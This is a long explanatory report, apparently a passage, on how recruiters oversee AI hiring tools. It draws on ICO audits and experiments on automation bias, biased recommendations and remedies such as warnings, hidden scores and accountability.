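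Most recruiters will not see that many applicants for one vacancy, and they do not usually keep a tally by ethnicity. Small numbers also cause false alarms. If a fair tool gives every applicant a 30% chance of selection, and there are 50 applicants in each of two groups, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's more than 40% of the time.

Civil society groups and trade unions told the ICO that employers should monitor aggregated data as standard practice rather than focus on whether specific people had received fair treatment. The arithmetic supports using aggregated data to find discrimination. But applicants also need a way to challenge mistakes, because a tool that selects every group at the same rate can still be wrong about an individual.

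Comparing groups also requires accurate information about who belongs to them. Several providers in the ICO's 2024 audits guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The ICO found that these guesses worked only for broad categories, and that the providers generally could not show that the guesses were accurate enough.

Wrong guesses can hide a real gap. Suppose the groups in the example are of equal size and the provider assigns a random 20% of each to the other group. The selection rates will then appear to be 28.2% and 22.8%, a ratio of 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule will seem to pass it.

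The ICO recommended that providers ask candidates directly, through an optional survey after the recruitment process. When it looked at employers in 2025 and early 2026, it found that most of their tools had an optional question of this kind. This is an improvement, though people who don't answer may differ from those who do.

### What providers and employers find out

The 2024 audits led to 296 recommendations, and the providers accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. The providers had all agreed to take part, so they may have been more careful than others. The audits left out generative AI, so they are a better guide to older scoring and matching tools than to a recruiter's use of ChatGPT.

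The audits found that some providers told recruiters little about how their tools worked and who was responsible for what. Some contracts were so vague that they "left recruiters in the dark". One provider of a search tool had tested it for bias only through an outside organisation, which used artificial data. The audits found much better practice at some makers of game-based assessments, which tested every data point before launch and had their experts compare the scores of different demographic groups after each recruitment campaign.

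Many of the employers that later gave evidence to the ICO had not fully assessed whether their use of the tools was fair or considered whether the outcomes were biased, according to the ICO's summary. There, the ICO describes the few that regularly reviewed outcomes for bias as outliers. In its fuller chapter on fairness, the ICO is more positive and says many employers reported asking developers about bias testing, running trials and monitoring results. Both accounts could be true if many employers did some of these things and few did all of them, but the ICO does not give numbers.

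The ICO also did not fully explore how accurate the tools were, so its follow-up cannot show whether employers knew the error rates. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (March 2026) called on employers to test regularly for biased outputs and suggested monthly reviews. An employer with 100 applicants per group each month would need nearly four months of data to have a good chance of detecting the gap in the example. It should therefore pool its monthly results rather than be reassured by each month in which it detects no gap.

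Employers often depend on others for this information. Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research and regulations on hiring systems whose parts come from different companies. One company may supply the software that extracts information from résumés and another may supply the ranking algorithm, while the employer sets the cut-off score. A part that seems fair when tested alone can still contribute to discrimination when combined with the others. In the nurse's case, the extraction software might record her career break as missing data, and the ranking algorithm might treat missing data as a lack of experience. Neither company would see the whole error, and the recruiter would see only a low rank.

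Sharma and Molamohammadi report that employers often get high-level summaries instead of detailed documentation. They add that New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for auditing but lets vendors refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. An earlier analysis of 116 audits filed under that law found missing demographic data and opaque methods. Even a good audit can go out of date, because companies update their software and employers change their cut-offs during the year. Recruiters can therefore lack information even when everyone believes they are complying with the law, but this evidence does not show how often that happens.

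### What recruiters work out for themselves

Interviews by Li and colleagues show how some recruiters fill these gaps. Between June and September 2020, the researchers interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals, chosen from 26 because they had the most experience with AI. Most of the software for finding candidates required no substantial training. Several recruiters taught themselves with webinars and online information, and some drew on their experience of other products, such as dating sites and music services.

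These comparisons led them to use the software in opposite ways. One recruiter "liked" suggested profiles to teach it his preferences, as he would on a music service. After he had liked several people who worked at Google, it showed him only Google employees. Another avoided rating suggestions, perhaps wisely, because she could only guess how this would affect her later searches or her colleagues'.

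The recruiter who saw only Google employees could tell something had gone wrong because the results were so extreme. He would probably have found it harder to notice a slight preference for graduates of certain universities. Even after he noticed the problem, he could not fix it because he had no precise control over the recommendations.

A talent acquisition manager was better placed to notice errors. Before his company introduced automated scoring, he had spent two years marking a paper version of the test by hand. He used the software's scores to decide which of 41 candidates to look at first, then compared the scores with his own assessments and treated a large difference as a warning. His experience let him judge candidates independently of the software, though recruiters can lose this skill if they stop practising it.

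Another company had organisational psychologists check whether an assessment was valid, and its legal team examine the effects on different groups, before buying it. This is good practice, but the recruiters who use the scores benefit only if someone tells them what the checks found.

The interviews took place in 2020, so they provide little evidence of how well recruiters understand newer tools. In its audits, the ICO found a similar divide among the providers' own staff who reviewed AI outputs. Reviewers were trained in what to check and what to do about problems when review was a formal stage, but those doing informal reviews typically had no training and were inconsistent. Neither source shows what proportion of recruiters have had training.

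### Why experience may not help

People often get better at a task by finding out when they were wrong. Recruiters can learn something about the people they hire, but they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. If the nurse takes a job at another hospital and does well, the recruiter who missed her will probably never know. Mistaken rejections look the same to the recruiter as correct ones, so a recruiter can become more confident over many years without becoming more accurate.

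The recruiter who read the Python résumé told Li and colleagues that she had had a lot of success with people who were only a 75% or 80% match on paper. She may well be right to look beyond close matches, but she cannot tell from her experience unless she knows how the people she passed over would have done.

Employers do not always collect the feedback they could. In a case described by the ICO, the employer did not track how often candidates its tool rated red got job offers. If it had, it could have followed those hires after they joined and compared them with hires rated green. But that sample would have been small and unusual, since recruiters would have hired only the red-rated candidates who impressed them. An employer could learn more by interviewing a random selection of the people its tool rejected, though this would mean some extra interviews.

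Providers can miss feedback too. The ICO describes one provider that relied on recruiters to report unsuitable matches but had not made this clear to them or given them a way to do it. Other providers reviewed a random sample of the AI's grades as well as the grades that recruiters had changed.

The random sample is important because recruiters' changes are not always right. One tool in the audits learned from the grades that recruiters had changed, which would help if most of the changes were accurate. But if the tool learned from the original recruiter in the signal detection example, 76 of the 88 changes would be mistakes, and the tool could get worse.

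### Whether explanations and training help

Training recruiters or showing them more about each score may not solve these problems. Sterz and colleagues conclude that training and confidence scores, which estimate how likely a system's output is to be correct, have had inconsistent benefits.

Signal detection theory suggests one reason, which is that training can lower a recruiter's threshold without making her more sensitive. Suppose the original recruiter takes a course that shows alarming examples of AI failures and becomes more suspicious of everything, like the lower-threshold recruiter in the table. She now catches 16 errors instead of 12 but makes 152 mistaken overrides instead of 76. Researchers who counted only the errors she caught would conclude that the course had worked. To find out whether training improves detection, researchers need to give people both wrong and sound recommendations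 and measure how they respond to each.

Explanations can also make errors harder to spot, if they make people more willing to accept whatever the system recommends. In the antidepressant experiment cited by the EDPS, clinicians did worse when wrong advice came with simple explanations. That result may not carry over to hiring, but it is a good reason not to assume that any explanation is better than none.

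An explanation is most likely to help when the recruiter can check it against something she knows. For example, "No ward experience in the past three years" would direct her to the nurse's career break, and she could judge whether it mattered, whereas "Low overall fit" would give her nothing to check. The two platforms that Privacy International tested gave little or no explanation of how their algorithms turned a CV into a number.

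*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops with a similar task, in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI model's grading of students' tests. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that directed their attention, such as learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses so they could look for points it had awarded wrongly, or concentrating on borderline cases. They also wanted more insight into how the AI made its decisions. The workshops were about participants' experiences and needs, so they do not show that these approaches would catch more errors.

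However, the theoretical case for directing recruiters' attention is good. Suppose a warning tool flags 100 of the 400 recommendations, including 15 of the 20 errors. If the original recruiter reviews only the flagged cases, and is no better at judging them than before, she corrects nine errors and wrongly overrides 17 correct recommendations. She catches three fewer errors than when she reviewed everything, but makes 59 fewer wrong overrides. She also has four times as long for each case, which might improve her judgement.

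*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a tool that alerts overseers to potentially unfair outputs. At a minimum, an alert would prompt the recruiter to check whether an output was plausible. With experience, she might learn to predict where the system was likely to be unfair. Whether these expected benefits appear in practice will depend on how many unfair outputs the tool misses and how many fair ones it flags.

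A recruiter who reads only flagged cases will miss every error that the warning tool misses. If the tool doesn't flag the nurse's three-year career break as unusual, the nurse stays in 41st place. The ICO therefore suggests reviewing both the cases where there is a specific reason for concern, such as an ambiguous input or a sign of possible bias, and a random sample of the rest.

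## Whether recruiters judge for themselves

A recruiter who has the power and knowledge to move the nurse up from 41st place may still leave her there because they don't look at her application. The recruiter may have good intentions, caring about fairness and meaning to check every application, but lack the self-control to do it.

### How attention fails

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to the first figure seen. A recruiter who knows that the nurse came 41st out of 60 is likely to open the application looking for the reason, and three years out of work will seem to explain the rank. Without the rank, the recruiter might have noticed the 12 years of experience first.

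People also get used to a reliable system. If 5% of its recommendations are wrong, a recruiter will find no error in 19 checks out of 20, and after a few weeks may be opening applications without really reading them.

Time pressure and fatigue make both problems worse. A recruiter who reviews 300 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, with no breaks, so they have to save time somewhere, and the score is a convenient shortcut. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a psychological theory in which people either weigh information carefully or rely on a quick cue, and are more likely to rely on the cue when they are short of time.

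These failures can look like a lack of knowledge, because in both cases the nurse stays in 41st place. One way to tell them apart is to give the recruiter a similar application without a score when she is rested and has ten minutes to read it. If she rates the applicant highly, she had the knowledge but wasn't using it. If she doesn't, she probably needs training or better information.

### People who followed biased recommendations

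*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far people adopt an AI system's racial bias when they screen résumés. It analysed 1,526 selections by 528 people. For each selection, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified men. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and memberships of student and heritage associations signalled their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone who did not choose him had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

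Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then, in random order, with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. The AI was simulated. To set a realistic level of moderate bias, the researchers had three language models rank résumés and measured how often white candidates ranked highest. They reversed this bias for some participants. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants chose people for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and others for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper.

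The table gives the percentage of recommendations that favoured white candidates, followed by the estimated percentage of participants' selections that did so.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
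| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Under severe bias, participants sided with the AI in 85% to 91% of selections. The AI always favoured the same group in this condition, so the share of selections favouring that group is also the rate of agreement with the AI. At other levels of bias, similar percentages do not prove that people agreed with the AI case by case, since they could have favoured white candidates as often as the AI did but in different selections.

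Participants who thought poorly of the AI were still influenced by it. Among those who called the recommendations poor quality, severe bias towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the rate at which they favoured white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant largely resisted severe bias that matched common stereotypes, but not severe bias that contradicted them. These exploratory comparisons suggest that people can guard against the biases they expect and still miss unexpected ones.

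The experiment is better evidence that the AI influenced participants than that they missed its errors. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could let the AI break the tie without choosing a worse candidate, and each selection was defensible on its own. Participants also saw each level of bias only once, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who followed the same recommendations for a year would be taking part in discrimination, even if no single choice was obviously bad.

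The researchers also excluded the least attentive work, the 15% of original selections in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended.

### The bias test

About half the participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the others took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures, and their speed is meant to show how closely they associate racial groups with high or low status. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

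Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices than those who took it afterwards. For high-status jobs, they favoured Black candidates about 13 percentage points more often, and the difference for Hispanic candidates was almost as large. For low-status jobs, they favoured Asian candidates about 13 points less often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the 13-point figures are rough estimates.

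The test seems to have changed whom people preferred rather than how closely they followed the AI. Wilson and colleagues reported no significant evidence that it made the AI's recommendations less influential. The test takes only about five minutes, so employers can use it easily, but there is no good reason to treat it as training in how to check AI.

### What may carry over to recruiters

The participants were members of the US public who signed up online and were paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes. They had no vacancy to fill and no employer to answer to. Professional recruiters have more reason to take care, but they also read far more applications and have more time to get used to a system. Hiring experience made no detectable difference within the sample, though few of the participants had probably hired as much as a recruiter does.

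Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* cites similar findings in medical diagnosis and in judging emotions. Biased recommendations would therefore probably sway recruiters too, particularly when candidates look equally good. That doesn't mean recruiters would follow them 90% of the time.

An earlier experiment did use people who screen applications at work. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, showed 694 French professionals an advertisement for an HR manager and two résumés. One matched the job exactly and the other was clearly less suitable. Some participants received no advice, and the rest received right or wrong advice from either an algorithm or the head of a recruitment agency.

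| Advice | Ranked the weaker résumé first |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Wrong advice from the human expert | 40% |
| Wrong advice from the algorithm | 55% |

The wrong algorithmic advice thus led about one in five professionals to choose the weaker candidate when they would otherwise have chosen the better one. Correct algorithmic advice produced no detectable improvement. Yet participants said they trusted the human expert more, including when the advice was wrong. Their choices were closer to automation bias, and they showed aversion to algorithms only in what they said. The experiment is nevertheless often cited as evidence that recruiters are averse to algorithms.

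Participants were in nearly the same position as a recruiter who could spot the error, since they had both résumés in front of them and had to answer questions about the differences before they chose. However, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux do not conclude that automation bias caused the bad choices. Even without any advice, more than a third of the professionals preferred the weaker résumé, so the right answer wasn't obvious. Some participants may also have reasoned that the algorithm had noticed something they had missed, which would be a mistaken judgement rather than a lapse of attention.

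Experience did not seem to help. Participants with more recruiting expertise were, if anything, more likely to follow the wrong algorithmic advice, though this result was borderline. More conscientious participants were less likely to follow it. Only 5% of the sample used such systems regularly and 63% had never used one, so recruiters who now use AI every day may respond differently.

*Comment l'intelligence artificielle transforme les pratiques de recrutement* ("How artificial intelligence is transforming recruitment practices"), a set of slides from Dares, the French labour ministry's statistics department, describes the same gap between stated trust and behaviour. It suggests that conflicting advice from an algorithm and an expert may lead recruiters to put in less effort, a kind of cognitive laziness. It also raises the possibility that recruiters do not answer questions about AI sincerely.

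### Whether better AI makes recruiters careless

It can also be reasonable for a recruiter to follow the AI without checking. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who can either follow the AI or make the effort to work out the right decision herself. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her, and the effort of checking reduces that to 0.9. Following the AI is worth the probability that it leads her to the right decision, so she will check only if she is less than 90% sure that it does.

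If a mediocre AI leaves the recruiter 80% sure about the nurse, she reads the application and gets the decision right. If a better AI leaves her 92% sure, she follows it and has an 8% chance of being wrong. So better AI can lead to worse decisions, until it is so accurate that checking would rarely change the decision.

The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. This also implies, oddly, that distrust of AI never does harm, because it can only make people check more. If recruiters often decide wrongly even when they try, both results become doubtful.

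Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience. They judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, deciding whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which decisions were right. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter worked either without AI or with one of three AI systems, and those with AI knew roughly how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the main results cover the other 32.

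| Assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Lower-quality AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Higher-quality AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the lower-quality AI spent about 50% longer on each application than the others. Those with the higher-quality AI spent about as long as those with none, so the worse AI seems to have made recruiters more attentive, rather than the better AI making them less so.

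The evidence that better AI produced worse decisions is weak. The two groups' accuracy differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI did better on a score that also reflected their confidence in each decision, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, the AI with 85% accuracy would have done much better without the recruiters. It would have got about 27 of the 32 applications right, whereas recruiters who used it got about 24 right. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore came from recruiters mistakenly overriding the AI. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was more than 99% accurate disagreed with it often enough to get about 15% of decisions wrong. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two imperfect systems differed in wording as well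 as accuracy. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The words may have affected recruiters more than the numbers did, and he doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would recur in a new experiment.

Experienced recruiters gained less than others from the two better systems. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their habit of thinking independently, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is nearly always right. On this account, the experienced recruiters who did badly with good AI were paying attention, so carelessness does not explain their results.

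Recruiters showed no sign of fatigue in the experiment. They worked a little faster in the second half of the main task, without becoming less accurate. But at 20 seconds each, 44 applications take only about 15 minutes, so this is weak evidence of how a recruiter performs on her 300th application of the day.

### Why people follow some advice and ignore other advice

More recent evidence on professionals and language models does not consistently show automation bias. In the 2025 study by Awuah and colleagues, evaluators of applicants for teaching jobs systematically disregarded GPT-4's recommendations, and a European Commission experiment also found low adherence to AI advice. But the recruiter who told Surati and colleagues that she could move candidates on "almost blindly" was also describing recent work, from late 2025.

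One plausible explanation is that advice has most influence when people have no firm view of their own. Wilson and colleagues' candidates were equally qualified, and many of Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's professionals found it hard to tell the two résumés apart. The evaluators of teachers, by contrast, believed they knew what made a good teacher and that the AI did not. If this is right, the same recruiter could rely too much on software when comparing similar applicants for a warehouse job and too little when choosing a ward nurse.

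So employers should not try to fix automation bias just by encouraging recruiters to disagree with the software more often. Dell'Acqua's recruiters often disagreed with it, and this made them less accurate. A recruiter exercises self-control by looking at the evidence before she decides, even if she then agrees with the software most of the time.

### Judging before seeing the score

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to hide the score until the recruiter has recorded her own view, so that she reads the nurse's application without being influenced by its rank.

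The evidence for this in hiring is mainly about how people feel. In *Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020), some participants received an automated ranking before they looked at candidates' information and others afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues report that those who saw the ranking first were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their own abilities. This suggests that recruiters would fairly readily accept seeing the ranking second, but it doesn't show that they would catch more errors.

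A recruiter who spends two minutes on each application would need more than 13 hours to judge 400 of them before seeing the scores, compared with 40 minutes to read the top 20. She could instead judge a random 40 without scores, which would take 80 minutes. This could not protect every applicant, but it would keep her in practice and show her where her judgement differs from the software's.

Judging first also has a risk, because people who have committed to a view may defend it and reject good advice. When the recruiter and the software disagree, she should therefore look at the application again rather than automatically keep her first answer or switch to the software's.

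### Warnings and accountability

Kupfer and colleagues tested the effects of warnings and responsibility in one experiment with 93 people, 90% of them students. Participants used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three errors in the dashboard for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

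One group received basic instructions. A second also received a warning that the system could make mistakes and an instruction to check its assessments. A third learned that the law made them responsible for checking and that they would have to explain their decisions afterwards.

The warning made people check more, at least on some measures. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the basic group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. But the warned group did not choose better applicants, although they felt they had. They averaged 4.4 correct choices out of five in both tasks, while the basic group averaged 4.1 in the first and 4.5 in the second.

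This is a good reason not to judge oversight by how many pages a recruiter opens. The extra checking took little time and participants didn't seem to resent it, but it made them more confident than their results justified. The experiment may still underestimate the value of warnings. Even without a warning, most participants chose at least four of the five best applicants, which left little room for improvement, and the sample was too small to detect modest effects.

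Participants who opened more of the detailed information tended to choose better applicants. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues found a similar link in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, and it was stronger when people searched for information on all the applicants equally. Neither study proves that checking caused the better choices, since careful people may both check more and judge better. If checking does improve choices, employers might do more good by having recruiters spread their attention evenly over the ranking than by warning them about errors in general.

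Telling people they were responsible had no detectable effect on how much they checked or how well they chose, even though they reported feeling more responsible. Malin and colleagues likewise found that neither stressing responsibility nor explaining the AI's shortcomings changed the link between how people searched and how well they chose. These results are evidence against relying on a policy sentence reminding recruiters of their legal duties.

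Stronger accountability might work better. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which people who were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. They also cite research in which decisions improved when people were responsible for how they decided, but not when they were responsible only for the result. A manager could therefore ask a recruiter which parts of an application she read and why they mattered. If each answer took one minute to write, answering for 400 applications would take almost seven hours, but answering for a random sample of 20 would take 20 minutes. The sample should include decisions that followed the software as well as overrides.

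Adding a second person is not a reliable substitute. In another of the flight-simulator experiments, crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Two recruiters who look at the same score together may both anchor on it, so a second reviewer is more likely to help if she judges separately.

### Time limits

A recruiter with 90 seconds per application cannot check much, so it makes sense to give her more time, but it is unclear how much this would help. Wilson and colleagues gave every participant four minutes and had no untimed group for comparison. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the lower-quality AI spent about ten seconds longer per application than recruiters without AI and were three percentage points more accurate, but some of that gain may have come from the AI's advice rather than the extra time. Ten more seconds on each of 400 applications adds up to about 67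 minutes.

An employer could easily enforce a minimum time per application, but a recruiter could easily get around it. A 30-second delay before the "approve" button appeared would add up to more than three hours over 400 applications, and she could spend that time doing something else. Limiting the number of applications she reviews in a day seems more promising, because it would reduce the pressure and the fatigue. It would also mean slower hiring or more recruiters, and none of these experiments measured what applicants would gain.

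### Less need for vigilance

Making the software less biased had a larger measured effect than any of these remedies aimed at its users. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time with neutral recommendations, 75% with moderate bias and 90% with severe bias. The 41-point gap between the neutral and severely biased systems is about three times the bias test's effect of roughly 13 points. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, argues in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that responsibility should not fall entirely on the people who use AI, because the scientists who build it know the risks and need to reduce the bias.

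This remedy may delay the software's launch, since finding the bias takes time, but it doesn't depend on a tired recruiter noticing the nurse in 41st place.

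## Whether recruiters' aims fit the job of oversight

A recruiter who has the power, the information and the concentration to move the nurse up from 41st place, but decides that it isn't worth the trouble, lacks fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues let an overseer weigh the risk against other interests, so the recruiter doesn't have to put fairness above everything else, but she fails the condition if she always puts filling the post quickly ahead of fairness.

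### One recruiter with two jobs

Many employers would have reason to judge a recruiter by how long she takes to fill a post, but her work as an overseer has no such visible measure. If she reopens the shortlist to add the nurse, her figures show a two-day delay, whereas leaving the nurse out has no effect on them, because nobody records the good applicants who never got an interview. Even a diligent and unprejudiced recruiter could respond to this by leaving the shortlist as it is.

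Recruiters who work for an agency also have to satisfy its clients. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people, ten of them recruiters, connected with a Danish agency whose software recommends candidates to its recruiters. Kaya and Bogers describe job seekers, client companies, recruiters and the agency as groups whose needs often conflict. In their survey of 246 job seekers, 30% said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and age was by far the most commonly suspected cause. If a client asked for nobody over 55, a recruiter might lose the client's business by resisting, but complying would be discriminatory even if the software was fair.

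Sometimes nobody has been given the job of oversight. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) examined how one organisation hires professors and found that no one was explicitly responsible for checking that each step followed the intended procedure. People who don't know that oversight is their job can hardly have aims that suit it.

### When the fair choice looks like the worse one

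Recruiting and oversight conflict most sharply when the recruiter can reduce unfairness only by inviting people who are, in Sterz and colleagues' phrase, "apparently less suitable". How hard this is depends on whether those people really are less suitable.

For example, a recruiter with five interview places might use software that transcribes and scores video answers. The applicant ranked fifth scored 72, and the one ranked sixth, whose first language is not English, scored 69. The recruiter knows that transcription errors lower the scores of non-native speakers by five points on average. If this applicant lost five points, her score should have been 74, and inviting her serves both of the recruiter's jobs. The recruiter can't just add five points, because her loss may differ widely from the average, but can play the recording to check. If the recruiter then invites her, the hiring manager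 will see that an applicant who scored 69 was chosen over one who scored 72, and will ask why.

The conflict is deeper if the transcript was accurate and the applicant gave weaker answers, perhaps because she had never had help preparing for interviews. Inviting her instead of the applicant who scored 72 would then probably lower the quality of the shortlist slightly. Whether fairness requires it depends on the employer's chosen standard of fairness, and a recruiter shouldn't have to settle that alone and in a hurry. An employer could avoid many of these choices by allowing a sixth interview, which takes about an hour, whenever the recruiter doubts a score.

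### Why a recruiter might leave an error alone

At least four different motives could keep the nurse in 41st place.

| Motive | What the recruiter thinks | What might change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ill will | She doesn't want people with caring duties on the ward | Taking her off the job |
| Indifference | The list is due at noon and the nurse is not her problem | Targets that count more than speed |
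| Loyalty to the employer | The hospital wants people who can start without retraining | A clear instruction from the hospital |
| Honest disagreement | Three years away really does make a nurse less suitable | Evidence, or an agreed standard |

The European Commission similarly says that hard restrictions suit people who use AI with bad intentions, while softer help suits those who mean well. An employer that treats every bad decision as prejudice will annoy loyal and undecided staff, but training courses are unlikely to do much about real malice.

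Loyalty to the employer is the difficult case, because employers normally want it and the definition of fitting intentions allows an overseer to consider the employer's interests. It becomes a failure of oversight when the recruiter stops asking whether an instruction is fair to applicants. A recruiter who disagrees, for example because she thinks that career breaks matter, may be right about some jobs and can still want to treat people fairly. Her aims seem to fit as long as she would change her mind if shown good evidence, and raises her objections openly rather than applying a private standard.

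Overseers with the wrong aims can also override too many outputs. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who deliberately override outputs to feel "needed".

### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested what professionals do when they know that an AI may discriminate. The first step, in February 2023, was to recruit 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy as "applicants". They spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers, and got 61 sums right on average. They also played a lending game in which they received 100 points, turned them into 300 and decided how many to repay. The sums stood in for performance at work, and the repayments for reliability as a borrower.

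The researchers then trained models to predict who would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used applicants' age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The interview score came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried software designed to remove bias, but couldn't get satisfactory results for both gender and nationality at once.

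The generic models were right 91.3% of the time for hiring and 91.7% for lending, and the fair models 84.5% for both. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a model that predicted that nobody would reach the top 30% would have been right 70% of the time. The researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the models on, and warn that they may have overestimated how well the models would work on new people. "Fair" means only that the AI ignored two characteristics. Experts who later discussed the study with the researchers questioned whether that guarantees fairness, since other characteristics, such as income, may be related to the two left out.

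Between June and August 2023, 1,411 professionals in the two countries, half in HR and half in banking, each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. Those in HR earned four points for every sum that an applicant they hired had got right, minus a wage of 100 points. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, and they took home about €6 on average.

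The professionals with the generic AI knew that it took gender and nationality into account. The instructions stated this and warned that relying on the AI might therefore lead them to discriminate. Participants then had to answer a question about whether the AI used these characteristics. On the choice screen, plus and minus signs next to each characteristic showed how it had affected the grade, so participants could see when the AI had marked a candidate down for being a woman. The other group's instructions explained that relying on the fair AI would ensure that they did not discriminate by gender or nationality.

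### How far the professionals followed the advice

Participants followed both AIs equally, but only slightly. The AIs graded applicants on a five-step scale. When one applicant was two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. This is far below the 85% to 91% agreement in Wilson and colleagues' experiment with severely biased recommendations.

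The table shows what this meant for the HR professionals.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sums by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Average sums if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Following the generic AI would have brought in 4.9 more sums, worth about 84 cents, while following the fair AI would have brought in 1.3 more, worth about 22 cents. The experiment therefore contained a small version of the recruiter's role conflict, because the discriminatory advice was also more profitable. Participants should have followed the generic AI more if they cared mainly about money and knew it was more profitable, or the fair AI more if they cared mainly about avoiding discrimination, but they followed neither more than the other.

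### Whose bias ended up in the choices

Although participants mostly ignored the grades, the AI changed whom they chose. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a woman and a man were otherwise alike. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared.

The generic AI strongly favoured men. In their shorter paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that it turned the bias against men into a bias against women. In the main analysis of their full report, they conclude more cautiously that it reduced the bias against men overall, and that a bias against women emerged among male participants. The cautious conclusion is safer, since they also found that the AI's grades for gender had only a marginal influence on choices.

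The result for nationality is clearer. The generic AI mildly favoured Germans, and participants who used it were less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI had no such effect, but it didn't stop German participants from favouring Germans. They could still see each applicant's nationality on the screen and use it. An employer that wants to keep a characteristic out of hiring decisions therefore needs to hide it from recruiters as well as remove it from the software.

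Participants' own preferences also affected their choices. When asked beforehand which characteristics mattered to them, only 17% called gender irrelevant and 10% called nationality irrelevant. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other. This gap did not shrink when the researchers accounted for participants' stated preferences, so asking recruiters about their aims would probably miss part of what drives their decisions.

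### Using advice only when it suits

Selective adherence means following advice that agrees with what one already wants or believes, and rejecting the rest. It would make oversight harmful in some cases, since a prejudiced recruiter could override a fair system and then cite a biased system's advice as objective support. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants adhered selectively, overriding the fair AI to suit their own preferences and following the generic AI more often when its advice matched them.

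The report's evidence for this is mixed. The generic AI did push men towards choosing men more than it pushed women to do so. But the report contradicts itself on whether the AI's preference for Germans influenced Italian or German participants more. If it influenced Italians more, the AI had the most effect on the people least inclined to agree with it.

A more direct test also fails to support the conclusion. If people used AI as an excuse, their stated preferences should have affected their choices more when the AI's advice agreed with those preferences. But their preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI.

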